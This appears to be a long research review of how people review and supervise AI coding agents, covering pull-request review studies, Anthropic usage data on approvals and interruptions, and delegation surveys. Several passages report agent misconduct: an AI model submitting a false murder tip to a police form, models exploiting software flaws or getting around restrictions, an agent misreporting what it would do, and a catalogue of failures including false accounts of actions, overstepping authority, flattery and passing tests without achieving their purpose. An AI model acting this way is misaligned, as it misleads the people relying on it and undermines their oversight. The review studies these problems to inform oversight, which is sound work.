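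Most studies of review use a subset of AIDev with 33,596 requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. All the requests went to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. AIDev also has a sample of requests by people, chosen to resemble the agents' requests. The reviews date from roughly the first seven months of 2025, so they concern agents much weaker than today's.

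The labels are sometimes wrong. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) excluded 1,044 requests labelled as human, about one in six, because bots or AI agents had created them.

### How much of the agents' work people review

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the agents' pull requests. Another 23% had been reviewed only by other AI agents, which left 16% with a recorded review by a person. People may also have checked some of the other 84%, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. The researchers had to count such cases as unreviewed.

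They then compared requests by agents and by people in the same projects. The last two rows here come from dividing their counts of comments by the number of requests:

| Requests in the same projects | By AI agents | By people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Had a person take part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Human review comments per 100 requests | 43 | 74 |
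| Human commands to an AI agent per 100 requests | 17 | 1 |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. The 84% therefore reflects where agents work more than how reviewers treat them. In the rest of the dataset's projects, a person took part in reviewing only about 10% of agents' requests. Some of those projects may have a single developer who runs an agent and merges whatever seems to work.

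In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' requests told an AI agent to do something, compared with under 2% on people's requests. Duma and colleagues call this steering and separate it from review. But their software identified steering by looking for an agent's name near a verb such as "fix" or "test", so telling Copilot to fix a failing test counts as steering, while telling a person to fix it counts as review, although both are corrections. The review category also includes remarks such as "thanks", so it doesn't measure only evaluation. Even counting both kinds of comment, people wrote fewer on agents' requests (60 per 100 requests) than on people's (75 per 100).

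### Questions for people, instructions for agents

A larger study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, covering 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation was about a particular block of code. When a person started the review, conversations were 11.8% longer if an agent had written the code than if a person had.

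In absolute terms, that figure means an average of about 1.97 comments per conversation about agents' code, compared with 1.76 for people's code, based on 6,519 and 116,874 conversations respectively. Later papers often cite it as a sign of extra work for reviewers, but the count includes the agent's own replies. Agents joined in about two thirds of the conversations about their code, whereas only about half of the conversations about human code went beyond one comment. Part of the difference may be that agents nearly always answer, while people often just make the change.

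Some of the extra conversation was wasted. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, but when the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, it replied that it could not create one.

Reviewers also corrected agents differently from people. Their opening comments on agents' code were less often questions meant to clarify the code or the reasons behind it (17%, compared with 31% for human code) and more often suggestions that neither asked a question nor named a weakness (33%, compared with 12%). Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent what it had in mind. But a question sometimes brings out a good reason for code that looks wrong, and a reviewer who only gives instructions won't learn that reason.

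In the same paper, 47.6% of conversations about human code ended with a related change to the code after the first round of human comments, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. This gap isn't good evidence that agents ignore corrections, because two thirds of the conversations about agents' code were still going at that point. Among those that had ended, about half had led to a change, much the same as for human code.

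Zhong and colleagues also compared people and AI agents as reviewers. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those that agents made. A request reviewed only by agents has probably not had a check equivalent to human review.

### Whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied a different collection of projects and found that one choice of definition can reverse a result. They looked at merged requests from 2,860 projects and recorded which humans had taken part in each discussion. The figures are averages across projects:

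| Humans who took part | Agent's request | Person's request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who wrote the code or ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the developer who ran it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' requests had independent human review, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent counts only as a tool, the developer was reviewing their own work, and the agents' share falls to 25.4%.

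The first figure measures how often an agent's supervisor, or somebody else, visibly looked at its work, and the second measures how often anyone beyond the supervisor did. Agents' work was more likely than people's to have been looked at by someone other than its author, but less likely to have had a second opinion. A second opinion isn't necessarily an escalation, because many projects assign a reviewer to every change, whether or not the author has doubts.

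### Why studies of the same records disagree

Agarwal and colleagues note that studies using AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's, whether projects accept them less often, and whether they take more effort to review. The answers depend on which agents and projects a study includes and which thresholds it uses.

The choice of agents in a sample can by itself determine whether agents or people have the higher merge rate. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of each agent's pull requests in AIDev that projects merged: 82.6% for Codex, 65.2% for Cursor, 59.0% for Claude Code, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot. A sample with 70% of its requests from Codex and 30% from Copilot would have a merge rate of 71%, and reversing the proportions would lower it to 55%. If people's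 rate were 65%, agents would do better than people in the first sample and worse in the second.

These are not rankings of the agents' skill either. Half of Codex's requests were closed or merged within about a minute, compared with 13 hours for Copilot's. A minute is too short to review much code, so developers may have inspected Codex's work before opening the request, without leaving a record, or they may not have inspected it at all.

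Merge rates also depend on who submits the code. Suppose that maintainers merge 90% of their own pull requests and 40% of strangers' requests, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Maintainers submit 80% of the agent-written requests and 40% of the human-written ones. The merge rate is then 80% for agents (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40) and 60% for people, even though reviewers favour neither. Now suppose that many strangers start using agents, so that maintainers submit only 20% of the agent-written requests. The agents' rate drops to 50%, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that reviewers had become less willing to merge agents' code.

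Duma and colleagues compared requests within the same projects, which removes differences between projects but not between submitters. A better comparison would follow the same developers in the same projects, on similar tasks, with and without an agent, though the developers could still choose which tasks to give the agent.

Measures of effort are harder still to interpret. Pansuriya and colleagues used information available when a request opens to predict fairly well whether it would be merged, but the same information explained little of the variation in how many comments it received or how long it took. They suspect that reviewers' availability and each project's routines matter a great deal. A request may take three days because reviewers examined it closely or because the only reviewer was away.

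### Whether scrutiny is weakening

The records also differ on trends. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent requests. They approved 30.1% of requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think reviewers with a growing backlog were inspecting less and approving out of habit.

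They argue that people who had learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely. That doesn't follow, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write, and it makes sense to check less when errors become rarer. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure code quality.

In the same projects, the approval rate for people's requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. But the 6,618 requests counted as human probably include some machine-written work, because AIDev's sample was the same size before Duma and colleagues removed requests by bots and agents.

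Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's requests. This trend is compatible with the previous finding, though the two seem to point in opposite directions, because more requests can receive a review while each review becomes lighter. Their data also include later months that AIDev does not cover.

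Agents' requests that only added tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, compared with 25% for their bug fixes, while the rates for people's requests hardly varied by type. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects choose what to review by how risky it seems. That is sensible if projects judge risk well, but a faulty test can hide faults in all the code it is supposed to check.

### What reviewers say they demand

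Records rarely reveal why somebody approved or rejected a change, so researchers have also asked. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and put matching questions to each of them about requests by people and by AI. 65% said they had less initial trust in the AI's code. One question asked what they would usually do if part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it:

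| Usual response | Person's code | AI's code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block it until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Reviewers mainly shift from asking for evidence to blocking the request. They also ask another reviewer more often, which is the response closest to escalation, but that increase could be due to chance. Reviewers in an open-source project can often leave a stranger's change unmerged with few consequences for themselves. A finance manager with a report due on Friday can't hold it up indefinitely, so the same doubt might lead her to escalate.

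When verifying complicated logic, 21% of reviewers said they would rewrite some of an AI's code themselves, compared with 11% for a person's code. Half would ask for clarification about an AI's code, compared with 71% for a person's, although the question about AI code would go to whoever had prompted the system. Some reviewers therefore seem more inclined to repair an AI's work than to discuss it.

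Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests on an AI's code, but less likely to treat passing tests as enough. For human code, 41% said that tests covering the risky behaviour were usually enough, compared with 24% for AI code. For AI code, 55% wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves. This caution is reasonable when the agent also wrote the tests, because an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests that check for the wrong behaviour.

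Missing or weak tests would stop about the same share of respondents from continuing a review whether the code came from a person (48%) or an AI (47%). But unclear ownership would stop 29% when reviewing AI code, compared with 15% for human code. They wanted to know that a person understood the change and would maintain it.

Reviewers' survey answers may not match how they review. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but more complicated code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. The survey also invited people to contrast human and AI authors, which may have exaggerated the differences. In Agarwal and colleagues' records, projects still merged agents' requests faster than people's in early 2026, after a median of two to three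 hours instead of about eight. Many of those merges probably involved developers approving code from agents they had run themselves, whereas the survey questions bring to mind code submitted by someone else.

### Who pays for the review

An agent reduces the effort of writing a change, but the work of checking it may fall on someone who didn't benefit. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report further answers from what appears to be the same survey. Of the respondents, 78% said they had more requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. One respondent objected to changes that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour to check.

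Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review. Developers complained that they had to work out the purpose of code that no human had planned, and some warned that tidy, professional-looking code made them less alert. These are opinions, and AI may have written some of the documents, but the complaints suggest why counting lines or comments would understate reviewers' work.

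Many reviewers protect their time by setting conditions before they review AI-written changes. In the survey, 67% required these changes to pass automated tests first, 57% wanted a clear description and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same conditions to everyone. If a description was vague and appeared to be AI-written, 65% would postpone or skip the review.

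Respondents were less willing to accept code from an AI than from a person, even when it had passed the automatic tests. For a tidying change meant to leave the software's behaviour unchanged, 52% would probably accept a person's version without further explanation, compared with 20% for an AI's. For security-sensitive code, few would accept either version on those terms (8% for a person's and 5% for an AI's). The question about AI always came second and mentioned an additional human explanation, so the measured gaps are probably too large.

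These conditions shift some of the work back to the submitter, who has to test and explain the change before anyone reads it. Respondents generally thought this was fair if submitters who did so could still get a proper review. Several said they would give detailed feedback to someone who had visibly made an effort but would only check whether a prompt-only submission was safe to merge. Newcomers may lose the most from this, since review is one of the ways they learn a project's standards. It can be hard to tell whether a beginner who used an agent understands the result until they answer a question about it.

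The researchers asked for one rule that would help, and 15% of the 171 usable answers were to send risky changes to a particular expert or decision-maker, such as the owner of the security code. With such a rule, escalation doesn't depend on reviewers noticing the limits of their own knowledge. Other respondents wanted to cap how many AI-written requests one contributor could have open. One respondent's team updates the agent's instruction file whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change in the code, though in an open-source project this helps only if the next contributor's agent reads the file.

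## Usage records: how supervision of AI changes with experience

A code reviewer usually sees an agent's work once it is finished, but the person who runs the agent can also approve each step beforehand, watch it work or stop it halfway. Companies that sell agents can record those choices. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and so has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give it more freedom. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers rely on a Claude model to read and classify the sessions. None of these records includes a human subordinate doing the same work, so they cannot show whether people would loosen their control over a person in the same way.

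### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action. Users could also let it act without asking. Those with fewer than 50 sessions allowed this in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions allowed it in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a prompt and stopping.

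Both figures can rise if people change how they supervise. A finance manager might begin by reviewing each payment before the agent makes it. She can refuse any she dislikes at that point, so she has little need to interrupt. Later she might let the agent work through the list while she watches, and stop it when it reaches a supplier whose invoice is in dispute. She now approves fewer payments individually and interrupts more often.

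This change of method probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose users interrupted at a fixed rate under each method, and all sessions had the same number of turns. To produce the published averages, they would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving each step and 21% when approving none, a very large difference. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

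A higher interruption rate per turn does not necessarily mean closer supervision. If a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain twelve, interruptions fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75, even though the rate per turn rises from 5% to 9%. The technology news site The Decoder considered the increase small, and experienced users did not interrupt the agent in 91% of turns.

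Many interruptions were not corrections. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. The interruption rate also misses some corrections, because users can wait for the agent to finish and then tell it to fix a mistake.

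The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so these users averaged about five sessions a day. Anyone who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions, so the difference between new and experienced users may partly reflect which people kept using it.

Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is compatible with the rise among customers, because it counts interventions per session and covers a period when the models were improving. The direction of change can therefore depend on the measure.

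Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. A company may still inspect the finished product later, but these records would not show it.

### When the agent stops to ask

A supervisor who no longer approves each step depends more on the agent to raise problems. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than its users interrupted it.

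The agent stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in 13%. In another 12% it needed a password or other access, and in 11% it sought approval before acting.

An agent's questions are referrals from subordinate to supervisor, but their number alone doesn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. An agent could ask ten needless questions about the layout of a budget and none about an exchange rate it had guessed. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may prompt others. To judge the questions, a researcher would need to know which uncertainties mattered and count how many of them the agent raised.

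### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) extends the evidence to April 2026, with about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. A model read each transcript, listed the important decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

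In the budget example, the manager would decide that the report must separate one-off costs from recurring ones, and the agent would decide how to build the spreadsheet. This division is sensible if she can judge the result without following each step. It is riskier if one of the agent's decisions changes the meaning of the report, for example if it drops invoices that have no date.

The study also rated each user's expertise at the task, which is different from experience with the agent. An accountant who has never written a program can be an expert at specifying and checking a reconciliation. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Most of this gap reflects differences in the work and the people. When the researchers compared similar tasks and occupations in the same month, each of the four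 steps from novice to expert added about 9% to the number of actions. Together, the four steps added about 41%, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

Expertise mattered most when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success in the transcript 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts may be better at seeing why the agent failed and telling it what to do differently.

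However, this result partly follows from how expertise was rated. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so catching the agent's mistakes raised a user's rating. Success was also judged from the same transcripts, and nobody checked whether the work proved useful afterwards.

In sessions that produced code, people in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above that of software engineers. This would fit the leadership experiment by Weidmann and colleagues, in which people who led human groups well also tended to lead agents well. But managers may instead be more likely to tell the agent it has done what they wanted, which counted as evidence of success.

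### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suggests that many users were approving by reflex, but adds that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate can't distinguish between those possibilities. Suppose the agent asks the finance manager to approve 1,000 payments, of which 30 are improper, and she refuses 30. If she refuses exactly the improper ones, her checking is perfect. If she picks 30 at random, she will stop about one improper payment and approve the other 29. Her approval rate is 97% in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which payments she should have refused.

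An experiment in the same article provides that information. An outside firm hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on coding tasks and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The result is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous steps without noticing them, but the rate may be different in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no personal files to lose. A finance manager may check a request to pay a real supplier from her department's account more carefully than they did, or less carefully because she has other work to do and nobody is evaluating her.

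The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This suggests that repeated approval weakens attention. Yu and colleagues suspected the same of code reviewers whose comments became sparser. But if testers who clicked through quickly also reached more requests before the dangerous one appeared, part of the decline would be due to differences between testers rather than the length of the session.

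People rejected 39% of the plans an agent presented, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. A user who approves nearly every command may therefore still be supervising the work at the planning stage. Rejecting a plan doesn't prove that the user checked it carefully, since reading it may just have given them a better idea, but the difference in rates is a good reason not to judge someone's attention by one kind of approval.

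Anthropic published these figures to support letting software approve most steps by default. It compared the testers with its own software, so a poor human result helped its case. Software approval became the default in August 2026 for new sessions on several plans. People who start using the agent now may never go through a stage of approving every step, so the February study's account of how supervision develops may describe a habit that the old settings produced.

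### Store managers who drew apart

Averages like these can hide opposite changes among individuals. If half of a firm's managers raise the share of work they give an AI from 50% to 80%, and the other half cut it from 50% to 20%, the average stays at 50%.

Researchers found signs of such a split when they followed 875 store managers who could delegate tasks to an AI system. They used a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical method, to infer each manager's willingness to delegate, which can't be observed directly, from recorded behaviour. The model estimates how likely a manager is to delegate at each level of willingness, and how likely she is to move between levels.

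An invented example with two levels of willingness shows how this works. Willing managers delegate in 80% of weeks and reluctant ones in 20%, and each manager has a 90% chance of staying at the same level from one week to the next. We start by assuming that a manager is equally likely to be willing or reluctant. After she delegates in the first week, the probability that she is willing is 80%, and after a second week of delegating it is 92%. If she keeps the work in the third week, the probability drops to 56%. She is still more likely to be willing than reluctant, because willing managers sometimes keep work too.

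Managers who recognised what the AI could do were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time. Others tended to reduce its role. The researchers describe a feedback loop in which a manager's assessment of the AI affects her willingness to delegate, which then affects her next assessment. One plausible reason is that a manager who stops using the AI sees little that could change her mind. In the laboratory, people revised their beliefs about an AI too slowly, but there they saw the correct answer after every round, whatever they had chosen.

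Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better, but requiring reluctant managers to delegate wouldn't necessarily improve their performance. Better managers may be quicker to recognise when the AI is useful, or the AI may suit some stores more than others. The model's estimates of willingness are also based on behaviour, so a manager classed as reluctant may want to delegate but have a store with unusual problems.

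### Experience with a person

Managers may also relax their control over a new analyst as he learns the job and they learn his strengths. None of these records can show whether managers do this faster or slower with an analyst than with an agent.

Even a seemingly neutral measure of experience, such as the number of pieces of work completed, could mislead. An analyst who hands in one piece of work a day needs about three years to reach 750, while Claude Code's heaviest users reached that number in five months. If managers check less with each approval, their checking may weaken much sooner with an agent than with a person, but this wouldn't follow if it weakens with years of knowing someone.

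AI agents also change differently from human subordinates. A manager can watch an analyst improve while he remains the same person, but a provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight. She may then extend the trust she built up with one version to another that makes different mistakes.

A company could make the comparison with its own payment system. It would need to plant the same errors in payments prepared by new analysts and by new agents, then record which payments the same managers refuse or refer to the controller over the first several months. Counting only approvals would have the same problem as the 97% figure.

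### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

People can step in to correct an agent only if they are watching it. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

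ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---:|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The discovery date comes from what Anthropic told the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records only after the company contacted them. The site had marked it as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators.

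Most of the delay therefore came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was a problem to escalate. The company then took nine days to notify the police. ABC News gives no reason for either part of the delay. The police called the whole two-month delay unacceptable.

The model's instructions, which ABC News quotes, barred it from buying anything, logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. A person with the same instructions would probably have realised that submitting a false murder tip was not allowed, or asked first, but a supervisor can't count on an agent to do either.

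Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude exploited software flaws or got around restrictions. The company judges that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House on those that involved government agencies and notified each agency. It is also trying to correct the behavior by changing how it trains its models, but success will depend on whether later models stop before submitting such a form.

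This case shows why checking a random sample is a poor way to find a rare, serious mistake, though one case can't show how often supervisors discover mistakes late. A supervisor who inspects 5% of an agent's actions at random has a 5% chance of seeing any particular form it submits. In the February study, only 0.8% of the actions by agents built on Anthropic's models appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, inspecting every irreversible action would take less than a fifth of the effort of inspecting a 5% sample, provided that the sorting software classified web form submissions as irreversible.

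## Surveys and interviews: what workers say they would delegate

Usage records cover only tasks that people have already handed to an agent. Surveys can also cover other tasks and include people who have never used an agent. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, and few surveys include the same questions about human subordinates. In most surveys, people want AI to do a good part of the work while a person stays in charge, but they disagree widely about which tasks to hand over.

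### A hundred tasks in 2019

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, listed 100 tasks, from scheduling a business meeting to diagnosing cancer, and asked about 1,000 American online workers to consider one each. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it, which is closer to a supervisor's position. The workers chose among four arrangements: a person works alone, a person leads and AI assists, AI leads and a person assists, or AI works alone.

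In both versions of the survey, the most common choice was a person leading with help from AI. People seldom chose AI alone, and no task had an average answer closest to full automation. Such an average was hard to reach, because at least half of a task's respondents would have had to choose AI alone, and each version had only about five respondents per task. Respondents judging the same task agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.06 among people imagining their own work and 0.17 among the rest.

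Trust in the machine's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.59 in the two versions. People were less willing to delegate tasks that seemed to need social skills or creativity, and those who wanted explanations from the AI were no less willing to delegate to it. The correlations with trust leave most of the variation in willingness unexplained. Some of the correlation may also come from asking both questions in one sitting, since someone who likes AI will tend to answer both favourably. The survey predates the agents people use today, so it is mainly of historical interest.

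Later research with workers found a similar wish to stay involved. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. They welcomed automation that freed time for more valuable work, but in arts, design and media they rated automation positively for only 17% of tasks. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workshops by Woodruff and colleagues with 54 knowledge workers from seven industries. Participants often expected AI to do menial work under human review, and they worried about losing their skills.

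### Doing the work and having the final say

The question "How much would you delegate?" is ambiguous because a worker can delegate some aspects of a task and keep others. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. A finance manager might let an agent write the entire budget report (execution), but she might answer its questions along the way (collaboration), decide what the report should argue (leadership) and insist on approving it before the board sees it (authority).

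A survey conducted between April and July 2026 asked 289 American adults who had used AI to rate nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they said how much they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. In 16% of answers they wanted AI to do nothing, in 15% they wanted it to do everything, and the rest fell in between. For workplace tasks, 11% wanted AI to do everything, compared with 25% for communication tasks. The workplace tasks included screening job applicants and drafting performance reviews, while the communication tasks included summarising meetings and making appointments. These labels are misleading for a manager, who does all of these tasks at work.

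On a five-point scale, people rated the tasks' need for collaboration with the AI at 3.24 and their willingness to let it lead at 2.65. When the researchers controlled for other factors, people who saw a need for more collaboration did not want the AI to do less of the work. A supervisor who wants frequent contact with an agent may therefore still be happy for it to do nearly everything.

The evidence on final authority is weaker, because Wheeler and colleagues had no rating scale for it and inferred it from what people wrote about how the AI should do the task. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. But the researchers hadn't asked about approval, and many others may have taken it for granted, so the figure can't show whether most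 people want final authority.

Respondents also rated how much they would trust each of three options to complete each task: a human worker (3.41), a team of a human and an AI (3.43), and an AI agent (3.02). These ratings compare human and AI delegates directly, but the survey did not specify how good any of them was, and it measured trust rather than the choice of delegate. Trust in the AI was again the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate, even after accounting for their general attitude to AI. People who worried more that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less, and that worry is a reason to keep a task even from a flawless agent.

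### Which conversations leaders keep

In *Delegating (or not) to machines*, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered studies of whether leaders would let an AI assistant talk to employees for them, rather than help the leaders write their own messages.

| Study and participants | Conversation | Use of the assistant |
|---|---|---:|
| 1: 206 managers | Asking staff for feedback | AI: 44% of the time |
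| 2: 1,199 adults imagining they were managers | Dealing with employees' problems | AI: 22% if its message was distant, 32% if it was warm |
| 3: 302 managers | Schedules, deadlines and other updates | AI: 41% of the time; human assistant: 49% |
| 4: 599 supervisors | Feedback on six topics | AI: 31% of sensitive topics, 71% of operational ones |

The researchers proposed that leaders hold back from delegating because they feel expected to show care and to stay in control. In the first study, 53% of managers gave reasons connected with care and 28% with control. The second study tested both explanations in an experiment. Participants saw either a warm or a distant message that ChatGPT had written to an employee who felt overwhelmed, and read that managers either could or could not fully customise the system. The warm message raised the share of communication they would delegate by 10 percentage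 points, and full customisation raised it by about 5. The descriptions were fairly blunt, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

Only the third study included a human alternative, an executive assistant with the same training and access to the manager's calendar. Managers would have used the AI about 7 points less than the person, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 points. They thought the AI would convey less care, which statistically accounted for part of the gap, but there was no clear difference in how much control they expected to have. A manager may give up some control whenever anyone speaks for her, in which case control would affect whether she delegates at all, and care would affect whether she chooses the AI or the person.

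Managers in the study by Raveendhran and colleagues would have declined to delegate 59% of this communication to the AI and 51% to the human assistant. Most of their reluctance therefore seems to apply to delegating to a person as well, although the researchers conclude that it is specific to AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found a similar preference for decision autonomy in the laboratory, but their participants were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. In the communication study, employees would know who was writing to them, so the manager's choice of delegate would also communicate something to them.

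In the fourth study, supervisors had other work to do while leading what they believed was a real team of strangers. For each topic, they could call the team members themselves or have an automated assistant do it. They readily used the assistant to ask about deadlines and task assignments, but mostly made the calls about bullying, verbal aggression and mistreatment themselves. Care and control may explain this, but so may confidentiality or fear of legal trouble. No human assistant was available, so the study doesn't show whether they would have let a colleague make those calls.

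The sensitive topics are also ones on which employees raise problems with their superiors. If the finance manager has an agent collect her analyst's complaints, she depends on the agent to recognise serious ones and pass them on. None of the four studies measured what employees would tell an AI.

### Customer service at start-ups

In 2026, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning asked 199 founders of North American technology start-ups how likely they would be to delegate customer service to humans, AI or a combination of the two. The average likelihood was 74.2% for humans working with AI, 42.2% for humans alone and 39.3% for AI alone.

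These add up to about 156% because the founders answered three separate questions instead of dividing a single choice. A company can do all three, so one founder could be 80% likely to use people with AI, 40% likely to use people alone for angry customers, and 40% likely to use AI alone for forgotten passwords. Rescaling the averages to add up to 100% would give 48%, 27% and 25%, but these would be market shares, which no founder estimated. The 74.2% is the average likelihood that founders gave for using the combination, not the share of founders who would choose it.

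The founders barely distinguished between people alone and AI alone, even though two thirds of their firms sold something that used generative AI. Their opinion of the technology explained only part of their willingness to use it. Founders who thought AI could match a skilled person on about half of inquiries still differed sharply over letting it work alone. The researchers randomly showed some founders optimistic information about AI's performance and others pessimistic information. Those shown the optimistic information rated AI's ability about 5 points higher, and their willingness to delegate to AI alone was about 4 points higher. Evidence of ability therefore affects willingness to delegate, but a founder may still worry about the brand or about who would handle a mistake.

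### What users do after an agent fails

Asking people about failures is harder than it looks. Mittal and colleagues, who studied complaints about agents on Reddit, counted as a failure any behaviour that departed from how the user expected the agent to do the job, even if the job got done. They left out cases where the agent simply lacked the ability. Starting with 120 posts, they built up a list of 23 kinds of failure and then used an AI model to search 163,487 posts for them. It found 6,623 failures. The kinds fall into seven groups:

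- giving a false account of its actions, tools or surroundings
- overstepping or misjudging its authority
- flattery, misplaced confidence and similar social faults
- passing a test without achieving its purpose
- ignoring instructions or departing from the plan
- wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time
- exposing private information

When the researchers asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of this sort. Written examples helped them remember more. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit also had almost no relationship to how many participants had experienced it. A firm that only asks its managers what has gone wrong with their agents will therefore miss many failures.

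The researchers did not count how many users repaired the work, told the agent to try again, took over or gave up, but individual accounts include several of these responses. One developer threw away all of the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand. Another stopped the agent, left its overbuilt solution out of the project and redirected the discussion. Both considered the failure minor and expected to delegate again, so a severity rating may be a poor measure of the work a failure causes.

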